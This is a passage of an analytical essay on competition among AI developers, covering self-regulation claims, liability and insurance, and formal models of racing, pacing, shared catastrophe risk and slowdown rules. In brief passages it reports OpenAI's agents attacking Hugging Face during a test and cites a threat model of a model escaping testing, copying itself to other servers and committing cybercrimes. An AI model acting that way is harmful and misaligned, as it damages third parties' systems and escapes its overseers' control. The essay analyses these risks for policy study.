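Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told NBC News in September, "I don’t think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). He thinks each company should take the time it needs when it finds a problem, and that it has plenty of commercial reasons to do so. In a post that month, he argued that people won't use agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for the harm they cause. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports his example of Meta delaying its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait.

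Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly said that market forces made new laws unnecessary, and that companies should move as fast as they can but pause if a product might be unsafe, according to Point.md's *Meta и Nvidia выступили против скоординированного замедления ИИ*.

Neither man objects to a company slowing down alone, and both think it will often be good business. If they are right, the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are wrong, because a company that stops to fix a dangerous model gains more from the added trust than it loses from the delay. Slowing down would then be its best choice even if its rival races.

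This is plausible when the harm falls on the customer. Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of costing its user $100,000. A user who knows this will pay $1,000 less for the agent, so the developer profits from any fix that costs less than $1,000 per user. If the same failure hurts a stranger, the price doesn't change, and the developer gains nothing from the fix unless the stranger can sue.

In a review of the economics of accidents, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) calls harm to a company's customers a product accident and harm to anyone else a non-product accident. Market forces give companies a reason to prevent the first kind even without lawsuits, but preventing the second kind depends mostly on liability. His example of a catastrophic non-product accident was a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes. In 2026,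 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Liability is weakest against the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. If a company with $500 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $50 billion. But the company expects to pay only $5 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

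Trout also finds that how careful a company is depends on what it thinks could bankrupt it. A company that mainly fears lawsuits may take more care than is efficient, while one that mainly fears poor sales tends to take too little. A developer that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing could easily fear poor sales more. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally from one specialised insurer. Developers would then pay for part of the danger in advance through their premiums, though insurers can't cover deliberate misuse.

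Competition doesn't always protect customers either. They often can't tell how safe a product is, and a company has less reason to pay for safety research when it shares the market with more rivals. Homeland Security Newswire gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. The Express Tribune reports that Meta agreed in August to pay about $18 billion to settle claims that it had misled people about the harm its social media could do to children. The settlement came years after the products became popular, and it equals less than four months of Meta's profit last year, which Townhall puts at $60 billion.

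Market pressure still helps prevent some catastrophes, because a fault that endangers the public can also endanger customers. A company that has read about the Hugging Face attack won't want an agent that breaks into systems without permission, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to fix that fault. But some customers are criminals who want help with cyberattacks, and a model that reliably provides it will satisfy them.

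### What someone must believe to favour racing

Suppose a slowdown reduces the chance of a catastrophe by *a* and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by *b*, and suppose a Chinese lead would be *h* times as bad as the catastrophe. If nothing else matters, racing is better when *bh* is greater than *a*. For example, if a slowdown by all American companies reduced the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points and made a Chinese lead 20 points more likely, racing would be better only if a Chinese lead were more than 15% as bad as the catastrophe.

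Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China won implies that *h*, the harm of a Chinese lead relative to the harm of a catastrophe, is close to one. At that value, racing is right whenever a slowdown raises the chance of a Chinese lead by more percentage points than it lowers the risk of catastrophe. Many people would accept that value if the catastrophe were a severe cyberattack, but it is much harder to accept if the catastrophe is human extinction, which would kill everyone in both countries.

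Someone who favours racing for the sake of medicine and wealth has to believe that a year's delay would barely reduce the risk of extinction, by less than 0.14 percentage points in the earlier example. That could be because the risk is already tiny, or because a year of research would do little to reduce it. Someone who thinks, like Hubinger, that the risk is above 10% can therefore consistently favour racing only if they are very pessimistic about what safety researchers could do with more time.

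Those who rely on customers to enforce safety have to believe that small failures will come before large ones and will hurt people who can switch to a competitor. Naam says he would reconsider his support for spreading AI widely if he believed that a model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Amodei and Coxon fear roughly that, so they disagree with him largely about the danger rather than the value of competition.

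For one company, *a* and *b* are both much smaller than for a whole country, but the test is the same. If Anthropic's slowdown reduced the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and made a Chinese lead 0.2 percentage points more likely, racing would be right only if a Chinese lead were at least half as bad as the catastrophe.

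## When racing is the best reply, according to formal models

Many people in the AI industry say that competition leaves a company no choice but to race. This is a claim about self-interest, so it could be true even if racing is wrong. Economists and other researchers have examined it with models that go further than the three payoff tables described earlier, by making the rewards and dangers depend on how fast or how carefully each company chooses to build. In some of these models rivals race to disaster, and in others they hold back without anyone forcing them. The models show which facts would make racing the best reply, though they can't show how dangerous AI is.

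### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

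A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the same as *h*, the harm of a Chinese lead relative to a catastrophe, and Bessent's remark about China implies a value close to 1.

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than skimping on safety. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* slightly, by *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s* times the enmity *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But with *n* teams it had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and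 in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

With private information, each team knows only its own capability, *x*, and chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk. With public information, everyone knows every team's capability, and the most capable team always wins. Its safety level is *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. If it were any safer, the second team would gain by taking more risk to overtake it.

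The table shows the chance of disaster these formulas give when *µ* is 1.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the danger because it makes losing worse. More teams raise it because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by cutting corners, and because the top two teams are usually closer together. Information raises it because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, takes risks it otherwise wouldn't.

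Adding teams can lower the risk instead of raising it. If *µ* is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk under private information from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the winner from a larger field is less likely to be weak. Under public information, the same change raises the risk from 12% to 27%.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that the danger can be greatest when there are two rivals. In his model, the least restrained product sets the risk for everyone, and stronger products win more often. A company with tighter limits than its rival can therefore loosen them to match, improving its chance of winning without adding to the risk. All the companies end up equally reckless, at a level set by the one that values winning most.

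In Polborn's numerical example, even the company that most wants to win values winning at only a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If a small advantage in strength nearly decides the contest, his formula gives a risk of catastrophe of at least 42% with two companies and 32% with five. If strength matters much less, the figures are 6.7% and 4.5%. The risk is lower with more companies because being slightly more reckless improves each company's chance of winning by less, while causing a catastrophe is just as fatal to it.

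*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of firms by assuming that the industry has a fixed pool of resources. When more firms divide that pool, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. So there is no general answer to whether one more frontier developer makes the race more dangerous.

### Short races and long ones

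In these contests, each company makes one choice and can't respond to its rivals. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a race with many rounds. Developers earn a benefit in every round, and the first to complete them all wins a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions. Unsafe developers skip them and work *s* times as fast, but have a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out their earnings. Conditionally safe developers start safely, then copy their rival's choice from the previous round.

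In this model, developers tend to imitate those who earn more, and none of them calculates a best reply. The model therefore shows which strategies would spread through an industry.

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Two developers split the prize whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast and lose their winnings with probability *p*. The developers are therefore better off if both are safe, provided *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*.

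Safe development spreads only if the risk of a setback, *p*, is higher than that, above 1 − 1/(3*s*). A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one. Adding the two cases together, the unsafe developer gets three times as much and gets it *s* times as fast, and the risk has to outweigh both advantages.

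If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between these levels, the developers would all be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway. With more than two developers, unsafe development spreads at even higher levels of risk, because a single unsafe competitor is enough to beat the safe developers in the race.

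Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm when the chance of disaster is below 33%, because all the developers gain from the extra speed. But this considers only the effects on developers, and bystanders would take a very different view of a 30% chance of a disaster that killed them.

In a long race, the steady income matters more than the prize. In one example, developers share 4 units in each round and the final prize is 10,000. Spread over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 units a round, but over a million rounds it is worth only 0.01. In long races, safe and conditionally safe developers do better than unsafe ones, unless setbacks are unlikely and others rarely catch unsafe developers. A conditionally safe developer starts cutting corners one round after its rival does. The rival's advantage therefore lasts only one round, which can be enough to win a short race but matters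 less in a long one.

The race in late 2026 could be long or short. Anthropic earns tens of billions of dollars a year from its existing models, as a developer would in a long race. But a company that expects recursive self-improvement to produce a permanent winner within a few years has reason to act as if the race is short.

### Racing and pacing against a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, considered Amodei's September proposal and asked when companies that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. In their model, each of two companies chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A company's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one unit.

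A safety threshold also rises over time, at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. It represents the state of alignment research, or how well institutions have prepared. If *g* is 0.5, safety work takes two years to catch up with what a company can build in one.

The hazard depends on *D*, the distance between the more capable company and the safety threshold:

- If *D* is zero or less, the hazard is zero.
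- If *D* is above zero, the hazard is *λ*₀ + *φ*(*D*). The first term is a jump in danger at the threshold, and the second stays level or grows as the leader moves further above it.

A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. The danger lasts as long as the leader is above the threshold, so a pause ends the danger only once safety work has caught up.

A company with capability *A* earns profits at the rate exp(*αA* − *βB*), where *B* is its rival's capability, *α* is the rate at which its own progress raises its profits, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. When the two companies race side by side, both companies' profits grow at the rate *α* − *β*, which is positive because *α* is larger than *β*.

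Fudenberg and Koh compare two sets of strategies. In the racing profile, both companies always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, a company that is behind races to catch up. The leader may race a little further, but then pauses until its rival or the safety threshold catches up. Once the companies are level and on the threshold, they advance with it at speed *g*. If they are level and slightly above it, they both pause. If they are far above it, they race.

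Suppose both companies discount future profits at 10% a year, *α* − *β* is 4%, *g* is 0.5, and the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. If both companies pace, their profits grow at 2% a year without danger, so each dollar of current annual profit is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02), or $12.50. If both race, profits grow at 4%, but the hazard lowers their expected value as a higher discount rate would, so each dollar is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.04 + hazard), or 1/(0.06 + hazard).

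| Hazard per year while racing | Chance of disaster within ten years | Value if both pace | Value if both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | $12.50 | $14.29 |
| 2% | 18% | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| 3% | 26% | $12.50 | $11.11 |
| 6% | 45% | $12.50 | $8.33 |

Pacing is worth more to the pair once the hazard exceeds 2% a year. These figures compare joint values, which are what the companies get when both race or both pace, so they don't show whether one company would gain by racing while the other paced. Fudenberg and Koh derive two equilibrium cutoffs to answer that question. When the hazard is constant, the lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and the upper is (1 − *g*)*α*. In this example the lower cutoff is also 2%. The upper cutoff depends on *α* itself, and is 5% if *α* is 10% and *β* is 6%.

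When the hazard is below 2%, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. If the two companies are level and one starts to race, it sets the frontier by itself, so the hazard is the same as in a joint race. Its profits are at least as high as in a joint race, because its rival is no further ahead than it would be if it raced too. By racing, a company can therefore guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race, whatever its rival does, and at a 1% hazard that value is higher than the value of joint pacing.

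Between 2% and 5%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the assurance game. Both companies would prefer the pacing equilibrium, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. In an example from the paper with somewhat different numbers, a company slightly ahead of a rival that always races earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races too, and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and then races. If the rival follows the pacing strategy instead, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety.

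When the hazard is above 5%, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing is no longer a best reply from every position. A leader that has just reached the safety threshold, with its rival some way behind, gains by slowing for a while even if the rival never slows. By pacing, it gives up later profits at a rate of 5% a year but avoids a hazard of more than 5%. This works only while the leader is ahead, because a rival that overtakes it will create the danger instead.

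These cutoffs can be high. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10%, or about 1% a year. That risk is too low to make the companies in this example slow down, because they count only the profits they would lose. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the harm to society.

Faster growth makes the problem worse. If profits grew at 20% a year in a joint race, the lower cutoff would be 10% a year instead of 2%. Faster safety work eases the problem because companies give up less by keeping to a safe pace. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75 in the original example, the cutoffs would fall from 2% and 5% to 1% and 2.5%. Spending on safety research can therefore weaken the incentive to race as well as reduce the danger directly.

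Whether racing is the best reply also depends on where the companies start. Suppose they are level but already above the safety threshold, and the hazard is 3%. Pausing together is worth more than racing only if safety work can catch up within about 2.6 years. If it would take longer, they would lose too much growth and face the hazard for too long while waiting, so they race even under the pacing strategy. At a hazard of 5%, they would be willing to wait almost six years.

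### When rivals can't see each other's models

In the middle range, companies can keep each other to a safe pace by threatening to race if any of them exceeds it. The threat is weaker if a company can race in secret. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a version in which a new model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release. A company that races during that time builds a lead before its rival can react.

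Pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the two, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, the formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about five months for a hazard of 2.1%, just over two years for 2.5%, and nearly five years for 3%. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when the companies only slightly prefer pacing.

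Secrecy is probably worse in reality than in the model. In this version of the model, a system can cause a disaster only after release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The model also gives every company the same top speed, so a company can't gain a permanent lead by using a secret system to speed up its research.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing a company's progress before release. Even a company that cares only about profit might want to let evaluators in if its rivals would then keep pacing.

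*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), gives a less encouraging account of partial transparency. It starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei said he would prefer that too. In the paper's model, a company that stops can never restart, and the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it.

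If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a definite limit. At some level of capability, a company would rather stop than continue even if its rival's technology stopped advancing. A company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop as well. If the rival takes a long time to find out, it may continue in the meantime, and racing forever can become an equilibrium.

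Trust also matters, because a company may suspect that its rival will never stop. In a simplified version of the model where both companies are willing to stop at once if the other does, every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low. At intermediate levels of trust, the companies may either stop immediately or race forever. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

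Better monitoring can then make matters worse at first. Each company would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped. If it will learn of the rival's decision fairly quickly, it loses little by waiting, so no company stops first. Immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information is dangerous for a different reason. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut corners, because it can't make its restraint depend on what the rival does next.

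### Racing when everyone expects to lose

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a catastrophe, however large, may not deter every company from racing, because a company that waits will suffer the catastrophe anyway if its rival goes ahead.

Suppose that deploying AGI costs $90 billion and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each of two companies $1 trillion. If there is no catastrophe, the first company to deploy gets a prize worth $150 billion and the other gets nothing. On average, the first company gains $135 billion from the prize, loses $100 billion from the catastrophe and pays $90 billion to deploy, which leaves it $55 billion worse off. The other company loses $100 billion on average from the catastrophe, so going first is $45 billion better than going second.

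The expected cost of the catastrophe is the same for both companies, so it doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second. Let *V* be the prize, *π* the chance that the system is safe, *D* the cost of the catastrophe to each company, *I* the cost of deploying and *S* the second company's share of the prize. Going first beats going second when *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), which is $100 billion here. Deploying is profitable overall only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*), which is $211 billion.

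Tan calls the gap between these two figures the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this gap. If *D* rises to $10 trillion, the first figure stays at $100 billion and the second rises to $1,211 billion. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar effect through a different mechanism. In their model, when the market is above a critical size, firms race to AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

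Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch a first strike can hope to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. In his model of an AGI race, waiting offers no protection because he assumes the rival will accelerate by default.

The result depends on that assumption. If neither company deploys, both get zero, which is better than losing $55 billion. A company that is sure its rival will wait should therefore wait too, so inside the suicide region the companies are again playing an assurance game.

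The size of the catastrophe also matters again if the rival might hold back for good. In the example, a company that waits loses $100 billion on average only if the rival deploys, so waiting is better when the rival is more than 45% likely to hold back. If the catastrophe costs $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 4.5%. Tan is right that a larger catastrophe does not deter a company that is certain its rival will go ahead, but it can be a very strong deterrent for a company that is less certain.

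A company that considers itself more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 10% chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe and its rival's has a 20% chance. Letting the rival go first now costs it $200 billion on average instead of $100 billion. Tan calls the extra $100 billion the "saviour premium". Because of it, the company must be about 73% confident, rather than 45%, before waiting is the better choice. If each company believes it is the more careful one, both will hurry. Tan concludes that a serious accident could speed up the race by convincing each company that its rival is too dangerous to be allowed to win.

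In one of the two remedies Tan considers, a regulator would make a company deposit money before deploying and keep it if the company deployed without an independent safety certificate. This penalty would not cancel out, because it would fall only on the company that went ahead. To make that company count both companies' losses, the deposit would have to be twice the loss the catastrophe would cause each of them. Tan accepts that this is impossible for the worst disasters, though a smaller deposit would still help.

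The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the runner-up gets more than about 34% of the prize. Tan also warns that monitoring alone might keep a race calm while AGI is distant but set off a sprint near the end, because a company that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system.

### Which assumptions fit companies and which fit states

Self-interest doesn't always compel a developer to race, but in these models it does when the hazard is too low to threaten its profits much, or when it expects its rival to go ahead whatever it does. Tan's companies race at levels of danger that would make Fudenberg and Koh's slow down, mainly because Tan's take the rival's deployment as given, while Fudenberg and Koh's can respond to each other.

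Repeated choice describes AI companies in late 2026 well. They release new models every few months and can change course when a rival does. But a company that expected its next model to settle the contest would expect no later round in which its rival could punish it. Governments face each other for decades, but they respond more slowly. A country that falls behind may need years to build the chip factories and power stations it lacks.

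A company that comes second in the AI market still keeps many customers, so the market is not winner-take-all at present. The winner-take-all assumption fits states better. Tan applies it to two "sovereign agents" and expects the winner to dominate the loser militarily as well as economically. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise treats the race to AGI as a series of interactions between the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would bring such dominance, but governments may race because they fear it would. Enmity is probably also higher between governments than between companies, as Bessent's remark suggests.

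The assumption of shared loss also fits states better than companies, because a government has more reason to count the harm to a whole population. Fudenberg and Koh's model, which includes only lost profits, therefore describes a purely commercial company well but probably overstates a government's willingness to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a calibrated model of the same incentives to calculate separately how much discounting, the hazard companies impose on each other, and the contest between them matter.

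Companies can see the models their rivals release but not the ones they keep internal. States have more practice at keeping secrets, but they have also given rivals access when they wanted an agreement enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites in 1987.

Most of these models also give the players identical payoffs, which fits neither case. In Polborn's model the payoffs differ, and the player most eager to win determines how much danger everyone faces.

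## How much one developer's slowdown achieves

A developer that slows down alone reduces the danger from its own models, but its rivals' models stay dangerous and may arrive sooner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November paper by the economist Li Gan, models this effect. In its main scenario, three equal firms race and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. If one firm almost stops its capability research and the other two respond in their own interest, the chance falls to 57%. If a common rule slows all three firms by the same amount, it falls to about 6%.

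### Three firms in a takeoff

The model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the top human experts at almost every mental task. Its main inputs come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for regulation. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries the 75% risk, which Gan interprets as the risk of people losing control of AI.

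At full speed, each firm uses 50% of its computing power (compute) for capability research (which produces stronger models), 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Compute doubles every six months, and the best models at the end do research ten times as fast as those at the start. But quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the speed of research, so a firm that halves its research share finishes in about 22 months, not 36.

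Having a capable model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each gain in capability. Gan gives these two sources equal weight at full speed. Both grow as models improve, so three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months.

Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both kinds of danger. A month of it at the usual 5% share removes about 8% of all later hazard, and a year removes 64%. A slower firm therefore knows more by the time it builds its most dangerous models, but it also spends more months with each of them.

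The firms also compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value. A firm that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with one in three if all three firms tie. A catastrophe caused by any firm wipes out the stakes of all three.

### The hurdle for another month of delay

Gan defines a firm's "hurdle" as the reduction in the takeoff's total hazard that makes the firm accept one more month of delay.

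If all three firms delay together, each keeps the same chance of winning the prize. Each firm loses only the 0.25% a month by which it discounts later profits, so that is the hurdle under a common rule.

A firm that delays alone loses the same 0.25%, plus another 2.5% because its chance of the prize falls, for a total of 2.75%. But it removes only a third of the hazard that all three firms would remove together. A month of delay is worth it to a single firm only if the same delay by everyone would cut the hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. That is 33 times the cut needed to justify the delay under a common rule.

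At full speed, another month would cut the hazard by just that 8.3%, so the racing firms stay where they are. Under a common rule, they would keep slowing until another month would cut it by only 0.25%. Research would then take 0.06% of their compute, takeoff would last 69 months, and the risk would be 5.8%. This would not be a complete halt, because compute grows so much in 69 months that by the end 0.06% of it exceeds all the compute the firms started with.

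Much of the benefit depends on how long the delay is. If the common rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the lowest risk it could achieve would be 47%.

More safety spending helps less when firms race. If every firm raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk under a common rule would fall to 4.1%. Racing firms would respond to the lower danger by putting 75% of their compute into capability research, and their risk would fall only to 53.6%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, under which six companies agreed to safety audits in September, to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race.

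### When one firm slows

The next table shows what happens when one firm cuts its research share from 50% and its two rivals adjust. The last column compares the fall in risk with the fall if the same limit applied to all three firms.

| Slower firm's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one firm slows | Risk if all three slow | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
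| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One firm out of three achieves a little less than a third of the benefit, mostly through its own restraint. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, near-total restraint by that firm would still have lowered the risk to about 61%, so the rivals' response accounts for only about four points of the 18-point drop.

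The rivals slow because one competitor has almost dropped out. Each rival now has nearly an even chance of winning the prize, so a month's head start is worth about 2.3% of its stake instead of 2.5%. Each rival's hurdle falls from 8.3% to about 7.6%, which lowers research to 35%. But this depends on the size of the prize. With the numbers Gan chose, rivals would hardly react to a very small slowdown. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up.

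Under the paper's payoff formula, a firm that nearly stops research loses about a fifth of its expected value, while each rival's expected value more than doubles because the rivals are safer and more likely to win. Cutting research to 5% lowers the firm's expected value by only about 3%, and cutting to 10% barely changes it, because the better odds of survival nearly make up for the worse odds of winning.

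This is a stronger case for moderate restraint than Gan makes. A firm that cuts its research share by four fifths lowers everyone's risk by seven points at hardly any cost to itself. But the formula counts only firms' value at the end of takeoff, not their sales before then, which a company with Anthropic's fixed costs could not ignore.

The fraction is similar if the danger is lower. In a second scenario, the risk is 25% when all three firms race and 3.8% under a common rule. If one firm slowed to the common rule's pace and the other two kept racing, the risk would fall to about 18.5%. That reduction is roughly 30% of what the common rule would achieve.

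All of these firms are equally careful, and each one's models are a separate source of danger. Gan's results therefore don't test Anthropic's main argument for staying in the race, which assumes that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. If the firm that slows was already safer than its rivals, its slowdown removes less than a third of the danger.

### The contest and the shared danger

Firms race faster than they would under a common rule because they are competing for the prize and because each ignores the danger it creates for the others. Gan removes these two problems one at a time to see how much each matters, and the answer depends on which one is removed first.

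| Order of removal | Risk at first | After one removal | After both | Share of the fall due to the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest first | 75% | 12% | 6% | 91% |
| Ignored danger first | 75% | 33% | 6% | 39% |

The order matters because each problem makes the other worse, so removing one also weakens the other. A firm that counts only a third of the danger needs a safety benefit three times as large to offset any gain from speed, including the gain from the contest.

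Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the fall in risk. In the scenario that starts from a 25% risk, it accounts for 69% if removed first and 20% if removed second, an average of 44%. So the contest is the larger problem only if AI is very dangerous. Otherwise, making firms pay for the risk they impose on each other would matter more.

### More firms or fewer

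Each additional firm raises the hurdle for every firm, because each then has one more rival to take the prize from and a smaller share of the total danger.

| Number of firms | Hurdle per month | Research share | Length of takeoff | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures assume that adding a firm doesn't by itself add danger, so four firms are together as dangerous as three at the same speed. If each new firm does add danger, firms may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case from one firm to five.

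If one of the three firms quit altogether, the risk would fall to 53% on the first assumption and, by the paper's formulas, to about 56% on the second. That is only slightly lower than the 57% that would result if the firm stayed in business but almost stopped capability research.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a fixed pool of resources, whereas in Gan's model each new firm brings its own compute. Their version is relevant to the worry that if a company quit, its chips and staff would go to its rivals. Even then, the race would become safer if the firms were equally careful, because fewer firms would together spend less of the pool on speed.

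Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources from outside the industry always brings AGI sooner. It may also make AGI more dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size at which firms start racing at an expected loss. They conclude that mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public developer could help under some conditions.

These results conflict with Polborn's because firms in his model gain an edge by loosening their limits. In Gan's model, firms gain by finishing early, and that gain grows with the number of competitors.

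### If every firm published its research

In Gan's model, open publication slows everyone to the pace of the common rule, provided that every firm publishes all its capability findings immediately. This differs from the usual view that open publication speeds up AI.

All the firms then work from the same body of knowledge and finish on the same day. Extra research no longer improves a firm's chance of winning the prize. It also brings everyone's dangerous models closer, including the firm's own, so a firm that speeds up bears the full increase in danger instead of a third of it. Both reasons for racing disappear, and research falls to 0.06% of compute even with no limit on speed. If the contest ended but firms kept their findings private, research would be 0.33% of compute.

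Real releases fall well short of this. A company that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes. By the paper's formula, a four-month head start, about the current gap between closed and open models, improves a firm's odds against a rival by 35%. Companies can also keep their best research private, and foreign developers can use whatever the others publish.

Gan counts only the danger of losing control of AI, so the model also leaves out what criminals could do with published methods. And it requires every firm to publish. A company that published alone would give up its secrets while its rivals kept theirs.

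### Rules a firm could set for itself

A developer that wants to slow down also has to decide how. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compared several rules using the same account of compute, danger and safety knowledge. A regulator sets the rules in that paper, but a company could bind itself to most of them.

They are based on four options from the AI Futures Project:

- a temporary pause in improving frontier models
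- compute floors, which are minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research (70% and 25% in its example)
- a model lag, under which a company does its AI research with an older model (nine months old in its example)
- a risk ceiling, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors

Gan adds a version of the pause in which the freed compute goes to safety research.

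How long any of these slowdowns can last depends on how soon a rival would catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan turns this into a 12-month deadline. The leader must reach each level of capability no more than a year later than it would have at full speed, because a rival could overtake it at any level. Gan does not model the rival itself or how it might react.

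The table gives the fall in risk, in percentage points from 75%, when each rule uses up the whole year.

| Rule | What the developer does | Main scenario | If safety research is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Limits capability research to about 8% of compute and gives safety research 25% | 58.6 | 15.3 |
| Pause with safety research | Stops capability research for a year and moves its compute to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 |
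| Pause for customers | Stops dedicated research for a year and uses all compute for customers | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| Risk ceiling | Slows whenever the hazard would exceed a fixed monthly limit | 10.5 | −24.5 |
| Model lag | Does capability research with a model about 21 months old | 6.8 | −12.1 |

The first two rules work best because they move compute into safety research early, when what the developer learns can still make every later model safer. The ceiling and the lag cause most of their delay late in takeoff, when each extra month with the current model is already dangerous. If safety research is weak, that added exposure raises the risk by more than the research lowers it. In some of Gan's other versions, where safety research becomes more productive as models improve or as compute grows, the ceiling works best.

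### Promising safety with a rival behind

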